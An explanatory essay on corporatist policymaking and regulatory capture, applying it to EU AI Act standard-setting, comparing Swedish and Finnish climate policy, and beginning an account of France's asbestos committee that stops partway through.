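# Corporatist policymaking and whose interests shape AI safety rules

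## What corporatist policymaking is, and who writes Europe's AI rules

Corporatism is a way of making policy in which the state gives selected interest organisations a regular, privileged role in preparing or carrying out decisions. These are usually employers' associations and trade unions, together called the social partners. A committee that seats both alongside the government is called a tripartite body. The word "corporatism" comes from an older sense of "corporation", meaning a guild, church or estate that governed its own members and dealt with the ruler on their behalf, and has little to do with big companies. After 1945 many Western European governments settled wages, pensions and job training in this way, and several still do.

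Corporatist policymaking, or something close to it, is now used for artificial intelligence. The AI Act, a general law the European Union passed in 2024, leaves much of the technical detail to committees and drafting groups that include companies. Employers and unions also negotiate over software used to hire, schedule and monitor workers. These arrangements may produce binding safety duties, or rules that favor the groups already taking part. Political scientists have argued for fifty years about what determines the outcome, mostly in relation to wages.

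### Corporatism and pluralism

Most scholars start from the definition of corporatism in Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974). Under corporatism, the state licenses or even creates a small number of organisations, and each has a monopoly on representing its category, such as farmers or metalworkers. Membership is compulsory, and the organisations are hierarchical and do not compete with each other. In return for the monopoly, they accept some control over how they choose their leaders and what they demand. Schmitter defined pluralism as the reverse on nearly every point, with an open-ended number of voluntary groups that compete for members and influence and that the state neither licenses nor subsidises.

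Schmitter offered both as ideal types, which no country matches in full. Of the countries he had studied, Brazil and Portugal, both then dictatorships, came closest. He also counted Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Austria and the Netherlands as broadly corporatist, but the link with dictatorship has hurt the term's reputation ever since. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, separate state corporatism from the democratic kind, which is the only one relevant here. Under state corporatism, as in Salazar's Portugal, associations pass a ruling party's orders downwards. Under neocorporatism, or liberal corporatism, a term they trace to Schmitter and the German political scientist Gerhard Lehmbruch, groups accept the primacy of an elected parliament and remain free to refuse cooperation.

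Lehmbruch and Schmitter also distinguished the structure of corporatism (how interests organise themselves) from its function (how associations and the state coordinate policy). One can exist without the other. In the 1990s, governments in Ireland, Italy, Spain and Portugal struck national pacts with unions and employers, although none of these countries had the strong, centralised organisations the theory called for. Much recent research therefore looks at function, and counts a process as corporatist when organised interests have an institutionalised and privileged place in preparing or implementing policy, meaning that they take part regularly, under a rule or a settled custom, and have greater access than others.

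These definitions form a scale. At the pluralist end, groups lobby and none has a guaranteed seat. Open multi-stakeholder consultation is slightly closer to the corporatist end. The government invites everyone with an interest to comment but makes the decision itself, and no participant commits its members to anything. At the corporatist end, a few organisations negotiate the content and then help enforce it. A rough way to place a process on the scale is to ask what would happen if one organisation left. An open consultation would continue with one fewer submission, but a corporatist negotiation would stall because the state was relying on that organisation's members to comply.

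### What each side gives

The bargain at the centre of corporatism is easiest to see in the incomes policies of the 1970s, Streeck and Kenworthy's main example. Full employment, which governments had promised, gave unions the power to push up wages and, with them, prices. Many governments could not lawfully or practically fix wages themselves, so they asked unions for restraint and offered in return lower taxes on small incomes, better pensions, more spending on training or stronger workplace rights. Union leaders then had to get their own members to comply.

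A safety rule can go through the same steps. The state wants to reduce a danger but lacks detailed knowledge of the machines or software involved, so it picks organisations that have this knowledge and can speak for the firms and workers concerned. These organisations contribute expertise, since their members know where accidents happen and which precautions are cheap. They also consent to the rule, agreeing not to fight it in parliament or the courts. Finally, they get their members to comply, which is the hardest contribution to deliver and the one that separates this bargain from ordinary lobbying. In return, the state gives them influence through an early look at drafts, a permanent seat, and sometimes the right to write the text.

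In corporatist policymaking, association members want their leaders to press demands as the members see them, while ministers want the leaders to be moderate and reliable. Leaders who side too much with their members stop being useful to the state, but those who side too much with ministers become an arm of the government and lose their members. Many incomes policies ended in roughly this second way. Unions promised wage restraint, their members rebelled, and the unions withdrew.

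### Why the bargain might serve the public

Nothing in this exchange guarantees a good result for people outside it. Theorists have offered several reasons to expect one anyway.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a narrow group enjoys all the gains from its demands and bears little of the harm, whereas an "encompassing" group, one that covers a large share of society, bears much of the harm itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demand brings a group's members a gain of 10 and does 50 of harm to society as a whole. A group that makes up 2 per cent of society bears 1 of that harm and keeps pressing the demand. A group that makes up 60 per cent bears 30 and drops it. Applied to AI, the argument favours broad employers' confederations, whose members include the hospitals, banks and factories that buy AI systems and suffer when they fail. It gives no reason to expect the same restraint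 from an association of AI developers alone. It also leaves out anyone whom neither employers nor unions represent, such as a patient or a bystander.

The evidence for Olson's mechanism comes mainly from wages and is weaker than the mechanism's fame suggests. Streeck and Kenworthy complain that most studies correlated centralised wage bargaining with unemployment or inflation and simply assumed the steps in between. Some researchers found that very decentralised bargaining restrained labour costs as effectively as very centralised bargaining, and that moderately centralised bargaining did worst.

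In the 1980s, Streeck and Schmitter used the term "private interest government" for an association that regulates its own members with the state's approval. European associations have regulated their members this way in product standardisation, quality certification, vocational training and parts of environmental regulation. The state gains information that it could not collect itself. Firms tend to trust their own association more than a ministry, and may prefer its policing to that of officials who do not understand the trade. The association gains status, and often the means to discipline members, because it controls services or certificates that they need. A few countries legally require firms to belong to a chamber of commerce.

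Self-government of this sort can become self-serving. To prevent that, Streeck and Kenworthy argue, the state must keep enough capacity of its own to credibly threaten to step in if the association fails. A line of arithmetic shows why the threat of legislation matters so much.

Suppose that a negotiated safety duty would cost a firm c. If the talks fail, parliament may pass a law. The firm puts the chance of that at p, and the law would cost it L. A firm that looks only at expected cost accepts the duty when

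c < p × L

Suppose L is 10, in any unit of money. If p is 0.6, refusing costs the firm 6 on average, so it will accept any duty that costs less than 6. If p is 0.2, it will accept only duties that cost less than 2. The firm would therefore accept a duty that costs 5 in the first case and refuse it in the second, although the danger the duty addresses is the same.

In this model, no firm agrees to a duty as costly as the law it fears, because p is never more than 1. Whether the public loses by this depends on how much safety the money buys. A duty costing 5 that engineers designed may remove as much danger as a clumsy law costing 10, or the 5 may be spent on paperwork. Firms can also lobby to lower p. If lobbying costs 1 and lowers the chance of a law from 0.6 to 0.2, a firm facing the duty of 5 does better to lobby, since its expected cost is then only 3. A firm may also hope that the others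 will sign without it. If nine firms out of ten accept the duty and parliament loses interest, the tenth escapes both the duty and the law. The other nine have reason to hesitate unless the association can bind the tenth, so the threat of a law works best where private interest government already works.

Danish pensions come close to a real example of corporatist policymaking. Mailand (2008), in *Corporatism in Denmark and Norway*, recounts how job-based pensions spread from no more than a third of Danish employees in the 1980s to nearly all of them. Employers feared large central funds under union control. The main union confederation gave up on persuading them and lobbied for a law, and tripartite committees spent 1987 and 1988 on four possible models without agreement. By the 1991 wage round, the unions had realised that no law was coming, and employers saw that they would have to accept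 pensions in some form. They settled on a fund for each sector, with equal numbers of union and employer representatives on the board and a union chair. By 2003 an estimated 92 per cent of employees had cover.

As the model predicts, the employers moved once they thought a scheme was inevitable, though they were not expecting a particular bill. The unions' hopes of a law had collapsed, which pushed them towards settling too. The scheme's success also hurt the people it left out, because a later government decided that, with coverage so high, it no longer needed the law its predecessor had promised them. The union confederation agreed.

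### The case against: capture and the cost of compliance

A long-standing objection to letting an industry help write its rules is regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that established firms welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest as a result of industry influence. Under this definition, a rule that serves the public is not capture, even if companies wanted it.

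Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described industry setting the agenda, for instance by steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that the government lacks. Most commentators on AI use "capture" in Stigler's sense, meaning that big firms back strict rules to shut out small ones. The interviewees instead worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily. None of them came from industry, so the counts reflect what informed outsiders notice, which may differ from what changes policy.

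*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing law, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what reporters chose to cover, and Birhane and colleagues do not offer it as a measure of how much capture occurs or what causes it.

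The channels through which industry influences policy closely resemble the claimed benefits of corporatism. The state invites organisations in because they know things it does not, but controlling information is also one of the ways industry sways policy in its favour. Corporatism has traditionally relied on unions to counter this. A union with its own engineers can contradict the employers' engineers, and its members get hurt if it fails to. This is a reasonably strong safeguard for factory machinery, but a large AI model could harm anyone, and it is hard to name an organisation that would play the union's part.

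The second objection is that even rules that work can cost small firms a much larger share of their sales than large firms. Many compliance costs are fixed, because a firm needs a documentation system, an outside audit and someone to run them whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. In an invented example, a large firm sells €500 million worth of AI products a year, a small one sells €5 million worth, and both earn a profit of 15 per cent on sales. A new safety duty costs every firm €1 million a year plus 0.5 per cent of its sales. The large firm pays €3.5 million, or 0.7 per cent of sales, which is a small part of its profit. The small firm pays €1.025 million, or 20.5 per cent of sales, and makes a loss.

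The large firm may lose less than its bill suggests. If four such small firms close and it picks up half their customers, it gains €10 million in sales and about €1.5 million in profit, which cuts the net cost of the duty to roughly €2 million. In the earlier inequality, a firm that expects to gain g from its rivals' departure accepts a duty when c − g < p × L. Because a smaller threat is enough to make such a firm accept, large firms' willingness to sign is weak evidence that a rule is sound.

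This argument has limits. A duty that applies only above a certain size, or only to the most capable models, falls on established firms and spares newcomers. But small firms can also cause large harms, so exempting all of them would leave a gap. Companies that want no rules also have reason to allege regulatory capture, and Wei and colleagues remark that some companies' accusations seem to serve their own interests.

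### What business and other groups want from AI rules

A 2020 consultation provides some evidence of how far business and other groups differ on AI. Between February and June, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, invited public comments on its plans for AI regulation and received 1,216 contributions. Excluding anonymous replies, private citizens and organisations outside the EU leaves 505 organisations, about 40 per cent of them companies or business associations. On a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), these organisations rated six concerns about AI, including danger to safety, discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights, and six possible legal requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and good training data.

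Everyone scored high. The average was 4.3 for concern and 4.5 for the requirements. Regression estimates put business lower than the rest on both counts:

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

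Technology companies seemed somewhat less worried than other businesses, though the difference was only weakly significant. They rated the legal requirements about as highly as other businesses did. Business replies were also a little less demanding in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The estimated business score for the requirements falls from 4.4 where the sector is weakest to 4.1 where it is strongest.

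The written comments contained stronger views than the averages suggested. One technology trade association warned that strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, would discourage innovation. A Brussels charity for undocumented migrants wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance, rather than letting firms regulate themselves. A trade union body wanted the law to forbid software that makes decisions about workers unless someone can explain those decisions.

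These are opinions from 2020, before ChatGPT and before any company faced an actual bill, and respondents could tick "important" without committing to anything. In June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act, about 150 business executives published a letter calling for laxer rules. The table also groups unions with public authorities, so it cannot show how the views of the two social partners, unions and employers, compare. It does suggest that business accepted the need for rules in each area but wanted fewer requirements, and disputes of that kind are often negotiated.

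### How much corporatism is left

Corporatism may be declining, which would matter to anyone hoping to use it for AI policy. *Disrupted Exchange and Declining Corporatism* (2011) reports that Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where it was strongest, remain among the most corporatist democracies in the world but are less corporatist than before. The paper attributes this to a breakdown in the exchange between governments and interest organisations, each of which now controls less of what the other wants.

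Christiansen, Mach and Varone think the decline of corporatism has been exaggerated. Business groups, unions and other economic groups fell from 71 per cent of all interest groups in 1975 to 58 per cent in 2010, but their share of seats on Danish public committees fell only from 89 to 84 per cent. Citizen groups, such as environmental or patients' organisations, made up 42 per cent of all groups in 2010 and held 16 per cent of the seats.

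Both accounts can be true, because the share of seats shows who is represented on government committees, while the number of committees shows how often the government sets them up. *Disrupted Exchange and Declining Corporatism* relies on the number of committees, which has fallen substantially. Mailand studied pensions, training and help for the unemployed, and concluded that corporatism was alive in Denmark and Norway.

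The influence of organised interests seems to depend a good deal on the policy area. *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, by Lundberg, Christiansen and colleagues, traced more than 40,000 seats on some 5,000 public commissions in Norway and Denmark from the 1970s and in Sweden from 1990. Organised interests kept a relatively strong place in health and education, had a mixed record in labour policy, the classic area for corporatism, and had little part in newer fields such as immigration. AI policy includes both established and new fields. Software that manages staff belongs to labour policy, where unions and employers already know each other. The safety of general-purpose models is a new field in which no organisations have a customary claim to a seat.

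### Who fills in the AI Act

The EU's elected institutions and governments wrote the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amended it, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems used in regulated products, such as medical devices, or for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models (such as those behind chatbots), which can do many kinds of tasks and go into many products.

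The Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards define what counts as appropriate. A European standards body writes these technical standards at the Commission's request, and they take legal effect when the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by its own means that it complies. Most firms prefer the safety of following the standard, so voluntary standards have much of the effect of law.

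The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records slow progress on the standards for high-risk AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them through private committees that include many company experts. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first standard, on quality management by AI providers, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in preparation.

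The Commission points developers of general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply with their duties. These include documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone for standards on these duties. It describes the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but according to the European Parliament timeline, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

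Neither instrument settles how an employer may use AI on its own staff. Much of that is left to labour law, collective agreements and works councils (elected employee bodies with legal rights to information, consultation or sometimes refusal). "AI safety rules" here therefore covers the duties of model developers, companies that put AI into products, and employers that use it to manage people. The hazards range from a model that helps someone build a weapon to a delivery app that makes its riders rush through traffic, so different organisations have a claim to help write the rules for each.

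### Five questions and an entrenchment test

Comparing such different cases requires a common standard. Here, a safety obligation counts as credible if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Is it specific? "Manage risks appropriately" leaves a firm to grade its own work, while a limit, a named test or a deadline gives an inspector something to check.
2. Does it cover the firms that create the risk? An agreement that binds only the members of an association misses any company that stays outside, and sometimes that is the most dangerous one.
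3. Does someone other than those firms check it? That may be a public inspectorate, an independent auditor, or a works council with the right to see the system.
4. Does a breach carry a penalty? A fine is the obvious kind, though a ban on sale or an order to switch the system off may cost more.
5. Is it hard to undo quietly? Repealing a law takes a public vote. A committee can soften a technical document at a meeting that few people notice, and a collective agreement can simply run out.

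The fifth question is more about secrecy than permanence. The EU temporarily weakened the high-risk duties by postponing them, but it did so through public legislation that opponents could object to.

The entrenchment test is a separate test of whether the rules, or the procedure for writing them, favour firms already in the market or already involved in writing the rules. The first step is to identify which companies, associations and unions had a seat or a vote, who chose them, and which affected groups had neither. The second is to work out whose costs rise, and above all whether the burden is fixed, as in the example of the €1 million duty, or grows with a firm's size or the danger of its product. The last is to check whether outsiders can enter the market under the new rules and join the body that will revise them. A committee may be formally open to anyone but still require more unpaid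 expert time than a small firm or a charity can spare.

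## Climate policy in Sweden and Finland

Corporatist democracies have tended to adopt stricter environmental policies than others. *Cooptation of ENGOs or Treadmill of Production* (Gronow and Ylä-Anttila, 2019) cites several comparative studies with this result, which mostly attribute it to the habit of including organised groups in decisions and seeking agreement among them. The finding is relevant to AI because emissions cuts, like safety duties, require firms to pay now to prevent later harm that would fall mostly on other people.

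Finland does not fit the pattern, because its climate policy was weak for decades even though it came fifth of 36 democracies in one well-known ranking of corporatism. Sweden, which shares Finland's political institutions and much of its history, was one of the leaders in climate policy.

### Strictness in 18 countries

Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, compared 18 high-income democracies between 1995 and 2009. Strictness is hard to measure, because a country can pass many climate laws that change little. Finnegan used estimates of how far government policy raises the price of energy from coal, oil, gas and electricity:

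Z = p + λ

Here Z is the effective cost to a sector of an extra unit of energy after taxes, subsidies, regulations and emission permits, p is the undistorted world market price, and λ is the gap between them. If energy worth $400 on the world market effectively costs a sector $500, λ is $100. Averaged over all sectors and years, λ ranged from $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark to $13 in France, and was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States, where policy on balance subsidised the fuels.

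The other variable is concertation, the part of corporatism in which a few large associations have privileged access to policymaking before a bill reaches parliament. Finnegan measured it on an existing scale from 0 to 2 of how routinely employers and unions take part in making policy. He changed only Japan's score, from 0 to 2, because its industry associations work closely with the government even though its unions do not. Using Japan's original score barely changes the results.

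Countries one point higher on the scale had a λ about 0.14 higher. The unit appears to be thousands of dollars, which would make the difference roughly $140 per tonne, a little over a fifth of the Danish average. When a country's own score rose by a point, its λ rose by about a third of that amount. Both estimates control for EU membership, economic growth, fossil fuel production and the governing parties' views on the environment. The comparison between countries also controls for constitutional obstacles to new laws.

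Consumers paid nearly all of the difference. Finnegan had no direct figure for households, so he used the service sector, whose estimates are based on household energy prices. For consumers, a one-point difference between countries was associated with a λ about 0.26 higher. For industry the figure was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. One reason may be that Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands often accepted voluntary promises from industry instead of energy taxes, and a price-based measure doesn't capture those promises.

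Finnegan argues that proportional representation, which usually produces coalitions, makes it less risky for governments to impose costs on voters, because a small swing rarely removes a government and voters cannot easily tell which party to blame. In his estimates, concertation went with stricter policy mainly in countries with proportional voting, and the link weakened as the gap between parties' shares of votes and seats widened. Sweden and Finland both use proportional representation, so the voting system cannot explain why they differ.

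### How compensation weakens opposition

Finnegan's explanation starts with the firms that lose money when energy prices rise. A government can ignore them or compensate them, for example with exemptions, refunds or subsidies. Compensation brings its own political difficulties, since the bargaining takes time and voters may resent the favours. Concertation reduces these difficulties because the government deals with a few associations that can commit their members, years of regular contact have built some trust, and the talks are private. Associations also have reason to keep their word, because they will need the government's goodwill on other matters.

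In return, industry supports the policy or at least does not campaign against it. Voters then hear less about what it will cost them, so the government can raise their energy prices with less risk of losing office. The first measures are easy for industry to meet, but later negotiations can gradually tighten them, and an agreement backed by all the main parties should survive a change of government. Where governments ignore the firms that lose from a policy, as Finnegan expects under pluralism, those firms fight it in public and press for its repeal once their allies return to power.

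If a firm receives compensation worth s for accepting a duty, the earlier condition for acceptance, c < p × L, becomes c − s < p × L. A firm that expects refusal to cost it 2 rejects a duty costing 5, but accepts it with a tax break worth 4. Compensation can therefore replace a strong threat of legislation, though someone else has to pay for it.

The form of the compensation also affects whether factories have a reason to cut emissions. A factory that pays the full tax on every tonne and gets a lump sum back still saves money by emitting less, but an exempt factory does not.

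The political scientist Matto Mildenberger is more critical of the same arrangement. He argues that corporatism gives carbon-intensive industries a lasting say in policy, which blocks abrupt change and keeps policy weak. Finnegan replies that Mildenberger implicitly considers only what producers pay, and that policy as a whole can be strict while industry pays little. Finnegan's results are consistent with both positions. Concertation was associated with higher energy prices overall, but there is no clear sign that it raised them for industry.

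Shifting the burden from industry to consumers works better for climate policy than it would for most safety rules. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government that spares a steel mill can make up for it by getting drivers to burn less petrol. Users of an AI model cannot make up for its flaws in the same way. If a rule spares the developer, a hospital that buys the model can take precautions, but it usually cannot repair the model.

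### Two neighbours

Finland emitted 10.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and Sweden 5.5, according to the latest figures available when Gronow and Ylä-Anttila compared the Nordic countries. Sweden had pushed for ambitious EU targets for 2020, while Finland argued against them. Sweden is almost as cold and thinly populated as Finland, though Finns often blame their emissions on cold weather and long distances.

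Both countries compensated industry. In 1990 Finland became the first country to tax carbon, but it exempted energy-intensive industry, which left the tax rather ineffective. Sweden charged consumers a higher rate than industry until 2018.

Gronow, Ylä-Anttila and colleagues (2019), in *Divergent neighbors*, argue that "corporatism" combines three things that can conflict. Inclusiveness is how wide a range of organisations takes part. Consensualism is how much policymaking relies on dialogue and agreement. The strength of the tripartite organisations is how much influence unions, employers and their partner ministries have. A country can score high on all three, or it can have powerful unions and employers who exclude everyone else.

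To measure the components, the researchers surveyed 192 organisations that try to influence climate policy in Sweden or Finland. They found that the Swedish network was more consensual and slightly more inclusive, and that tripartite organisations were stronger in Finland. Gronow and colleagues conclude that inclusiveness and consensus, at least among the more influential organisations, seem to favour ambitious policy, whereas strong tripartite organisations can work against it when they form a coalition that excludes environmental groups. *Advocacy Coalitions and Policy Outcomes*, an earlier conference paper on the same comparison (Yla-Anttila, Gronow and colleagues, 2016), reports that Sweden's ecological coalition included influential research institutes, ministries and businesses as well as environmental groups. In Finland that coalition consisted mostly of environmental groups and was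 isolated.

Gronow and Ylä-Anttila describe the Finnish case in more detail. In 2014 they listed 96 organisations, asked experts to check the list, and surveyed the organisations, 83 per cent of which responded. Each respondent marked which other organisations it worked with over the long term and which it considered influential. An algorithm then sorted the network into groups whose members worked mostly with each other.

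The study found three coalitions. The strongest contained the Ministry of Employment and the Economy, the main business associations, the largest union confederation and the three largest political parties. On average, 37 per cent of the network named a member of this coalition as influential, compared with 19 per cent for a member of the environmental coalition. Four other ministries, including the environment ministry, formed a third coalition with research institutes and two state-owned energy companies. This coalition had more working ties to the business and union coalition than to the environmental one.

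Business had more influence than labour inside the leading coalition. Three quarters of the network named the Confederation of Finnish Industries as influential, 58 per cent named the environmental organisation WWF, and about a third named the union confederation. Individual environmental groups had a good reputation in Finland, but they mostly partnered with each other and with two smaller parties, the Greens and the Left Alliance.

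The survey is also relevant to the opposite worry, that groups moderate their demands in return for being included in policymaking. The political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues argue that this happens in Norway, where the state funds environmental groups and includes them in policymaking. Finnish environmental groups had not softened their demands. On a scale from 0 to 1 for supporting action on climate change, their coalition averaged 0.90, against 0.65 for the business and union coalition. But they were never close to the centre of power, so the Finnish case provides little evidence about what would happen to groups that were.

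The unions' role fits poorly with Mancur Olson's argument that broad organisations restrain themselves. Climate damage spreads across the world, and Finland has only about 5.5 million people. If the damage fell evenly, the members of an organisation representing every Finn would bear less than a thousandth of it, but the jobs in paper mills and steelworks are all in Finland. Similarly, a union may be a good check on software that injures its own members but a poor one on a product whose victims live elsewhere.

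### The quiet opposition

American opponents of climate policy have spent heavily on public campaigns, often casting doubt on the science. Finnish newspapers contained very little of this, yet Finnish policy was weak. *The quiet opposition* (Vesa, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila, 2020) looked for opponents who worked out of public view. It used the 2014 survey and articles on climate change published in two national newspapers between 2013 and 2017. An assistant read every fourth article and coded the 1,263 statements made by organisations.

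The survey asked organisations whether national competitiveness and Finland's energy supply each mattered more than tackling climate change. Based on these two answers, Vesa and colleagues placed 21 of 80 organisations in a "pro-economy" coalition. Nearly half were companies or business associations from energy, forestry, agriculture and similar industries. The coalition also included two large industrial unions and three economic ministries. Almost none of its members disputed the science, and only two organisations in the whole survey, a small association of sceptics and the metalworkers' union, doubted that humans are an important cause of climate change.

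| | Pro-economy | Pro-climate |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 21 | 46 |
| Average influence in the eyes of others (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of ministries they work with | 21% | 12% |
| Often use the media to influence policy | 21% | 56% |
| Average number of articles quoting them | 0.8 | 4.7 |

About 60 per cent of the pro-economy organisations often took part in formal policymaking, such as hearings, and 45 per cent often lobbied policymakers directly. These rates were no higher than expected for organisations with the same influence, but the group was unusual in rarely using the press. According to Vesa and colleagues, this was because it already had sympathetic officials in the ministries, and because most Finns saw climate change as a threat, so publicity could only have hurt its case.

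There is less evidence that the group is powerful than that it is quiet. On average, its members were not considered more influential than others. They worked with more ministries if only ties reported by both sides are counted, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when a report from one side is enough. Gronow and Ylä-Anttila found a dominant coalition in the same survey, but they grouped organisations by who worked with whom rather than by what they believed, so their coalition also includes the big parties. Both papers show that opponents of ambitious policy had access, but neither follows a particular bill from draft to law or shows how opponents used that access.

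### Other explanations, and what has happened since

Because the comparison covers only two countries, any lasting difference between them could explain the gap. Energy-intensive metal, technology and forestry companies have long been important to Finland's economy. Heavy industry could have caused both Finland's weak climate policy and its strong alliance of employers and unions, in which case the alliance would not be the cause of the policy. Sweden also has a great deal of hydropower, which lowers its emissions regardless of who sits on its committees. Gronow and Ylä-Anttila acknowledge that they did not test all the relevant causes. The timing is also a problem, because the survey measured the network in 2014, 24 years after Finland exempted its heavy industry.

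Finnegan's larger sample helps less than it seems to. Concertation scores changed over time in only nine of the 18 countries, including Sweden but not Finland, so the estimates based on changes within a country contain no information about Finnish corporatism. The comparison between countries includes Finland, but corporatist countries resemble each other in many ways, which makes the effect of corporatism hard to isolate.

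One such resemblance is who owns the companies. Finnegan and Meckling (2026), in *Fighting the Future*, studied American energy-related firms between 2012 and 2020 and found that those listed on the stock market opposed climate policy more than similar private firms. Firms with one or a few large owners opposed it less than firms with many small owners. They argue that cutting emissions costs money now and brings returns later, and that some owners are unwilling to wait. Banks, families and foundations own more of industry in Scandinavia and Germany, which may have made business there easier to deal with. Finnegan and Meckling offer this as a complement to the argument about institutions and have not tested it across countries.

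Recent events in Sweden fit the theory less well, because it predicts that a negotiated policy will survive elections. In 2023 Ulf Kristersson's centre-right coalition presented a climate plan that relied on EU measures and offered little new domestic action in the short term. Business associations, public authorities, climate researchers and the environmental movement criticised it. *Varningen*, a report in Aktuellt i Politiken, a newspaper close to the opposition Social Democrats, cited preliminary official figures showing that Swedish emissions fell by 3 per cent in 2025, but its headline warned that existing measures would not meet the targets. The government's own climate report of November 2026 also shows a widening gap to both the national targets and Sweden's EU commitments, according to Sandin's *Regeringens facit* (2026) in the newspaper *Syre*.

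On 4 December 2026, Kristersson presented his new government's programme. Sandin (2026), in *Det här vill regeringen med miljöpolitiken*, noted that it included a promise to meet the EU commitments but did not mention the national targets. The chair of Sweden's largest environmental organisation called for a complete change of course from the previous term.

Finland had meanwhile moved the other way, at least on paper. Before the 2019 election, every major party except the populist Finns Party agreed on the need for ambitious climate policy, and a 2022 law set a target of carbon neutrality by 2035, ten years earlier than Sweden's. The law does not guarantee that Finland will meet the target or show which country is doing more in 2026, but the gap in ambition that the network studies set out to explain has narrowed or closed. Elections and changing party coalitions in both countries may explain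 the recent shifts better than a pattern of corporatism measured in 2014.

### The five questions and the entrenchment test

The carbon taxes are the closest thing here to a safety obligation on firms. Each sets a specific amount per tonne, but they fall short on coverage, because Finland exempted the industries that emitted most for their size and Sweden charged industry less. Tax authorities check what each covered firm owes and can penalise those that do not pay. The EU's emissions trading system, launched in 2005, put a price on emissions from heavy industry and power stations in both countries, but it did not come from national negotiations.

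Sweden's national targets are just as specific, but they bind the government, not individual firms. The country's climate act sets no fine for missing them, but it does make a retreat easy to notice. According to Regeringskansliet's *Klimatredovisning* (2026), a publication of the government's own offices, the act requires ministers to report on the climate to parliament every year with the budget bill. Swedes could therefore read in November that the gap was growing. So the answer to the fifth question is yes for Sweden, but only in the sense that the government could not weaken its policy unnoticed. In Finland, the more important weakening came earlier, through the exemptions introduced with the tax, which an annual progress report would not have revealed.

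Finnish climate policy entrenched established firms more than Swedish policy did. The economy ministry, employers and unions formed the leading coalition in Finland. Consumers and ordinary businesses paid the tax while the largest energy users did not, which favoured established heavy industry over any rival with a cleaner process. Because the tax rises with the amount of fuel a firm burns, it does not burden small firms as a fixed compliance cost would, and it does not keep firms out of the market. Swedish policy favoured industry too, but ministries and companies there also worked with the environmental side.

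Finnish environmental groups reported attending hearings, sitting on advisory committees and helping to draft laws about as often as the other coalitions did. But only one of the eight environmental groups in the survey reported a working relationship with a ministry that the ministry also reported.

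## The French asbestos committee, 1982 to 1995

Finnish unions allied with employers on climate policy, where most of the damage falls on other people. French unions did something similar on asbestos, even though it killed mainly workers. From 1982 to 1995 they sat with producers, officials and doctors on the Comité permanent amiante (standing committee on asbestos), which argued that France could keep using asbestos safely. France banned asbestos from January 1997, later than Germany, Italy and the Scandinavian countries.

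The senators Dériot and Godefroy (2005) give the fullest account in *Le bilan et les conséquences de la contamination par l'amiante*. Their French Senate inquiry heard from former committee members, ministers, unions, employers and victims' groups, and used the committee's minutes.

Asbestos is a cheap, fireproof mineral fibre that went into about 3,000 products in France, from roofing sheets to brake linings. Its dust scars the lungs and causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears 30 to 40 years after exposure. In 1906 a French labour inspector reported an unusually high number of deaths at an asbestos textile mill, but the administration filed his report away. Britain limited dust in asbestos factories in 1931. By 1965 a Paris medical library held the proceedings of a New York conference that detailed the risks. France introduced its first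 limit specific to asbestos only in 1977, after researchers at the Jussieu university campus in Paris found asbestos in their own buildings and began a campaign.

### Who set it up and who paid

Dominique Moyen proposed the committee in 1982, after an international symposium on asbestos in Montreal. He ran the Institut national de recherche et de sécurité (INRS), a workplace safety institute that employers and unions manage jointly. He told the senators that he had wanted the two sides to keep talking without committing themselves to anything. Dériot and Godefroy call him the committee's founder, but they also write that asbestos producers set it up after returning from Montreal, so it is not quite clear who took the lead.

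The producers had reasons to want such a body. At an industry conference in London in 1971, the British chairman urged companies to seek a role in drafting future regulations. He said British rules would have been far harsher without a research council the industry had created.

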